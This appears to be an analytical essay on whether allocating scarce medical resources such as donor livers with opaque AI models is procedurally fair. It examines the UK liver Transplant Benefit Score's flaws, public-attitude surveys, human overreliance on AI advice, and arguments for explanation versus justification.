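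BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than those over 60, and that the gap between younger and older patients grew to 156 days under the algorithm. (The gap grew fourfold, although the headline implies that the wait itself did.) A long wait can also be miserable for patients who survive it, but the TBS counts the days they are alive regardless of their quality of life. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organizations, a patient who got a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years, becoming too ill to work and doing little except nap on the sofa.

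A patient group recognized the problem with the cap from what the score was supposed to predict, without needing to examine the model's inner workings. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's 2015 warning, made three years before the launch, that a five-year limit would understate how much young people stood to gain.

### Why cancer patients rarely got livers

The scheme's other fault was harder to see. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a March 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe and Harrison, showed that the TBS predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. This supposed advantage lowered the cancer patients' scores. For the scheme's first three years, apart from a suspension during the pandemic, they rarely got livers through the TBS.

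This resembles the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, where a person noticed the mistake by reading the model. The TBS also consists of readable regressions, but reading them did not help much. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the TBS uses separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. No single weight therefore shows cancer prolonging life. The fault appears only when someone simulates patients, switches the diagnosis and compares the predictions.

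The letter drew replies in *The Lancet*, which a reader summarizes in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues. Raj and colleagues replied that young cancer patients tend to have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also noted that the TBS had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle objected that MELD, which the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The stable livers may explain the pattern in the data, but they do not justify predicting that a patient with cancer will survive longer than a patient without it whose liver tests are the same.

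NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the weights and baseline curves in October 2022, before the letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues describe that revision as a correction of the bias against cancer patients, although in April 2025 the patient organizations were still asking whether it had worked. Readable models do have an advantage here, because officials could refit the regressions and later set the weight for being in hospital to zero, whereas a neural network has no single number for them to change.

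### Did the scheme save lives?

Despite its faults, the TBS may have served patients better than the system it replaced. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, and survival after transplant did not fall. But the scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list, which let very sick patients get livers from anywhere in the country. Some of the improvement may be due to that change rather than to the score.

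Later results are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the ninety-month review, published in October 2025, the figure was between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

### A patient with nobody to appeal to

Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the waiting list in July 2021 and was still waiting two years later, aged 31. Narayanan and colleagues recount her story from a *Financial Times* investigation. She learned by accident that an algorithm was ranking her, and found that her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. No doctor could override the score, and there was no appeals process.

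Meredith eventually found a web calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and used it to compute her score and see how much her age counted against her. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that people can understand how an algorithm behaves without understanding its internals. That is mostly right, and it is a problem for Rueda and colleagues, because a hospital could offer the same kind of calculator for a neural network. Meredith could use such a calculator to see that being older would raise her score, but not to check whether the model was right about that.

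The scheme fell short of accountability for reasonableness on publicity and appeals, although its models were ordinary regressions. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* told patients in 2018 to expect a letter explaining the new score. But seven years later the patient organizations still complained that the weight of each variable was unclear, and asked for a public, peer-reviewed account of the calculation.

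A formula's score also need not be final. In the United States, according to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, a hospital that thinks MELD understates a patient's urgency can ask a national board for a different score. British doctors do have discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because those livers go to transplant centers rather than to named patients. But this helps a patient like Meredith only if her own center gets a suitable liver and chooses her for it.

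An official review has since proposed to change much of this. PSC Support represents people with a bile-duct disease that often begins in young adulthood. In *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, it welcomes the review's draft recommendations, which include a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a public calculator and the immediate introduction of appeals. PSC Support considers the calculator a prerequisite for appeals because patients can hardly contest a score without knowing what it is. It also notes that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

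The policy that took effect in October 2025 kept the TBS. That winter, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter.

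## When opaque algorithms may still be used, and what critics say

The title of the article by Rueda and colleagues says that procedural fairness "demands" explainability. Their last section is more lenient. They write there that using opaque algorithms to allocate scarce health resources is "problematic, but not completely dismissable", and that a highly accurate black box may be justifiable in some circumstances. They expect developers to keep producing such models for some time, so they give hospitals five pieces of advice:

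- Monitor public preferences, to avoid a backlash.
- Attend to context and scarcity, because opacity matters more when some patients will go without.
- Treat the algorithm's output as a prediction, and leave the decision to people.
- Give institutional explanations, which say why the hospital adopted the algorithm and which ethical criteria guide its use.
- Weigh the alternatives and the costs, including the cost of not using the algorithm.

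They do not say which of these recommendations a hospital must follow, or what would rule a model out. A hospital could follow them all and still rank patients with a program that nobody can explain. On the most charitable reading, Rueda and colleagues would call that hospital's procedure unfair in one respect but think it could still be the best available.

### What the public prefers

Rueda and colleagues cite two studies of public attitudes. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence* (2022), Nussberger and colleagues found that people want AI to be both interpretable and accurate. But when the two conflict and the stakes are high, as in allocating scarce treatments, people tend to sacrifice interpretability. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues asked two citizens' juries,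 in which members of the public deliberate before voting, to weigh accuracy against explainability. Most jurors preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, but they valued explainability more in criminal justice.

In a later survey, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (2023), Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues recruited 200 people in the UK through an online platform and kept the 172 who passed two attention checks. Of these, 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, compared with 84.3% for medicine in general. Respondents also divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy got the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy.

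This was a small pilot. The question about acceptability did not mention a human alternative, which the researchers admit may have made the answers more favorable to AI. Dividing points also doesn't show how much accuracy a person would give up for a model she could understand. Still, all three studies support the same conclusion.

That is awkward for Rueda and colleagues. They warn that opaque allocation could reduce trust and so threaten public support for transplantation. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues call the claim that explanations promote trust at least partly an empirical one, and their results give it little support. When they asked whether people would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated livers, 72.7% disagreed and 10.5% agreed. (They add that a 10% fall in donations would still be serious.)

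The surveys also raise some doubt about the moral argument. Most people who answer such a survey don't know whether they will ever need a liver, or how high they would be on the list, so they have good reason to want the system that saves the most patients. Many philosophers think choosing without knowing one's own place is a good way to work out what is fair, and here it seems to favor accuracy.

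Rueda and colleagues reply that a referendum cannot settle an ethical dispute. They are right, and a patient refused a liver may be owed reasons even if most healthy people would not insist on them. But they concede that the studies show the value of explainability "should not be overestimated" when it conflicts with accuracy. This brings them close to London's view on scarce medical resources, which they set out to oppose.

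Two findings from the liver survey support their view better. The survey found that 87.2% of respondents wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI, and 73.3% thought AI was less likely than humans to consider the nuances of a case. People may care more about having someone who can overrule the model than about understanding how it works.

### When a delay is as bad as a refusal

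Rueda and colleagues distinguish prioritizing patients, which only puts them in order, from rationing, which leaves some of them without the resource. They think opacity is not so troubling if an algorithm decides who gets an intensive-care bed first and everyone gets one eventually. If three livers are available and at most three compatible patients are waiting, a hospital may likewise prefer accuracy to explainability because nobody will be excluded. If some patients will be excluded, the hospital should weigh the use of an opaque model more carefully.

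But a delay can kill. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of dying on each day that she waits for a bed, and an algorithm makes her wait ten days longer than another patient. Her chance of surviving those ten days is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the hospital has exposed her to about a 40% risk of death without refusing her anything. Liver waiting lists work in much the same way, since they officially only rank patients, but some of the lower-ranked patients die every year.

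Rueda and colleagues could reply that a patient who dies waiting never gets the resource, so her case was rationing all along. This fits their definition, but it makes the advice hard to follow, because the hospital has to choose its algorithm before it knows who will survive the wait.

The example of the three livers has a similar weakness. Livers differ in quality, so even if every patient gets one, one patient gets the worst. If it fails, that patient will want to know why the algorithm gave it to her.

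A better question would be how much a patient could lose by being ranked lower, whether through a delay, a worse organ or a refusal. A hospital could then use an opaque model quite freely to schedule appointments that can safely wait, but only rarely to allocate livers.

### Who makes the decision

A model may predict that a patient will live for three years after a transplant, but somebody still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to pass her over. Rueda and colleagues therefore say that AI should support human and institutional judgment rather than replace it, especially when nobody can follow how the AI reached its prediction. They count everything that leads to an allocation as part of the process, including the committee's discussion and the reasons it gives, so the hospital must at least explain its decision even when nobody can explain the prediction.

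Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. The publications, from 25 journals over six years, showed no consensus and no trend toward one. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that make decisions on their own, but not those that advise a doctor. They criticize some defenders of explainability for confusing the two, or for writing as if a doctor with an AI tool would consult nothing else.

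The review quotes Rueda and colleagues in its discussion of justice, and the criticism fits the quoted passages fairly well. In one passage, Rueda and colleagues move quickly from an unexplainable procedure to a decision that nobody can check. But their advice distinguishes predictions from decisions, which is the distinction Blackman and Veerapen accuse their opponents of missing. Blackman and Veerapen don't discuss that advice. In practice the two positions are close, since both would let a hospital use an opaque tool as long as a person decides.

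Both positions also assume that this person will use the tool well. Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use it to question whether explanations would help doctors catch errors, but it raises at least as much doubt about whether doctors can catch errors without explanations.

Buijsman collects more evidence of this kind. In one experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time when working alone, but only 53.9% of the time with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. They ignored good advice, keeping their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one and spent less time on the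 task, which suggests they had stopped checking the system's advice.

Neither experiment involved doctors or organs, and a transplant committee might be more careful. But the experiments show that a hospital cannot assume its decisions will be as accurate as its model, or that a signature means someone has thought about the case. In the UK liver scheme, a signature would have meant even less, because doctors could not override the score.

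Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, though opaque AI may help them reach it. He would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, because people tend to either copy or dismiss such output. One of his better examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests hypotheses to consider and tests to run, but does not give a diagnosis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI.

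Another example is a health insurer that automatically pays claims that an AI scores highly. Employees judge the remaining claims without AI, so a customer whose claim is rejected can ask a person for the reasons.

Buijsman admits that there is limited evidence that explaining the AI itself would improve decisions. In most studies, showing people which features a model relied on has made little or no difference, although explanations designed for a particular task have sometimes reduced overreliance. He also accepts that if an opaque system led to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes would favor it. His case would then rest on people's autonomy and their ability to contest decisions.

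Buijsman does not cite Rueda and colleagues, but he improves on their advice by specifying which tasks an opaque system may do.

Donor livers are a hard case for Buijsman's view, however. An insurer can approve claims automatically because paying one customer takes nothing from another. Giving a liver to one patient denies it to everyone else who could have used it, so even an approval must be justified. A model that ranks patients for a particular liver also comes very close to making the final decision. On Buijsman's view, an opaque model probably shouldn't do that, though it could suggest further tests before a patient joins the list.

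### Institutional explanations and justifications

Rueda and colleagues say that when nobody can explain a prediction, patients who ask should still get an institutional explanation, an idea they take from Theunissen and Browning (2022). The hospital would say why it adopted the algorithm and why it accepted less explainability for the sake of accuracy. It would also confirm that the developer took precautions against unfair bias and a poor fit with the local population, and state the ethical principles behind the allocation.

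This information is useful, and the British patients who struggled to find out how their liver score worked would have welcomed it. But every patient on the list would get the same answer, and Rueda and colleagues want patients to have a subject-centric explanation. A patient can learn from an institutional explanation that the hospital ranks people by expected benefit, but not why it expects her to benefit less than someone else. Rueda and colleagues acknowledge this gap and claim only that such explanations "partially satisfy the value of explainability".

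Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think the gap matters much less. They argue that people subject to automated decisions are owed a justification, not an explanation. Their article appeared in the same journal but doesn't cite Rueda and colleagues.

Babic and colleagues start from a distinction between motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. Suppose John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has a contagious disease. This explains his act but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues think explanations of algorithms are meant to provide motivating reasons, but that morally it matters whether there are good normative ones. If Tom is low on a kidney list, the hospital should tell him how it weighed his need,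 his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of life against other patients' claims. It might add that it never considers race or religion.

They also argue that popular methods for explaining black boxes explain less than promised. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model that gives the same result for a single person's case, then presents that model's weights as the explanation. But a straight line can match a curve closely at one point and be far off elsewhere, so the weights that "explain" Tom's place might not explain anybody else's.

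Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, identify a further problem. They point out that a model can give two groups equally good results while judging them by different criteria. To rule this out, they require that people who are alike in all relevant features x have the same distribution of explanations E, whichever protected group A they belong to:

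P(E | x, A = a) = P(E | x, A = b)

They then show that a method cannot certify that a model meets this condition by only feeding it cases and observing the outputs. A developer could build a model that behaves fairly on the cases an auditor tries and unfairly on real applicants. The method would give the same explanations for this model as for a fair one. A hospital therefore can't make a black box procedurally fair just by adding software that generates explanations.

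Babic and colleagues are persuasive about the limits of this software, but less so about justification. They compare justification to the review of an appeals court, which asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons support the ruling and ignores what actually moved the judge. The trial judge's reasons, though, are about the specific case. A hospital can give good reasons for using an opaque model but may have none for placing Tom 57th rather than 40th.

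Another of their examples weakens their own argument. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. That is true, but their distrust would be justified, and it would be possible only because they could see the rule. If a black box had learned the same rule, the hospital could sincerely cite need and benefit to justify Tom's place, and neither the hospital nor Tom would know about the penalty.

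Babic and colleagues still favor simple, explainable models for critical decisions where such models work. They look for an alternative to explanation because simple models often cannot handle images, genetic data or full health records. Liver and kidney scores mostly use a few dozen recorded variables, so for these organs a hospital can often give both a justification and an explanation.

### The cost of an explanation

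Rueda and colleagues say that before a hospital adopts an opaque model, it should ask whether the model significantly improves on existing systems, what patients would lose without it, how much money it would cost, and what environmental damage it would cause. This is their most practical recommendation, because a hospital can investigate all of these questions before using the model to rank patients.

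Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainability can never improve performance and may reduce it. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm cannot be more accurate than the best algorithm overall:

best accuracy among explainable algorithms ≤ best accuracy among all algorithms

This is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is, and the difference may be zero. A hospital can also choose only from the few algorithms that developers have built and tested, and the best of those may well be explainable.

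Opaque models have so far shown little advantage in transplantation, so a hospital that followed the advice of Rueda and colleagues would usually reject them without having to decide whether procedural fairness demands explainability. If an opaque model did save more patients, they would have the hospital count those extra lives as a reason against rejecting it.

### How others have used the article

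Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly works, listed 41 works citing the article by April 2026. Some citing authors present its position as stricter than it is. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the view that black boxes are inherently problematic because a fair process requires transparent explanations. Blackman and Veerapen quote it as an argument for explainability. Neither group mentions that Rueda and colleagues would sometimes allow opaque algorithms.

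Rueda and colleagues write that "explanations are due to patients", but they do not assert a right to explanation. They only suppose that patients who lose their place on a waiting list may feel entitled to ask what the allocation was based on. They also say that the explanation hospitals should provide need not cover the algorithm's inner workings.

They do not claim a legal right to an explanation either. Blackman and Veerapen report that it is disputed whether even European data protection law grants one, because the wording that most clearly supports it is in a non-binding part of the regulation.

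The text supports a moral duty for hospitals to explain their general policy to any patient who asks, but it does not establish that patients have a right to know why the model gave them a particular score.
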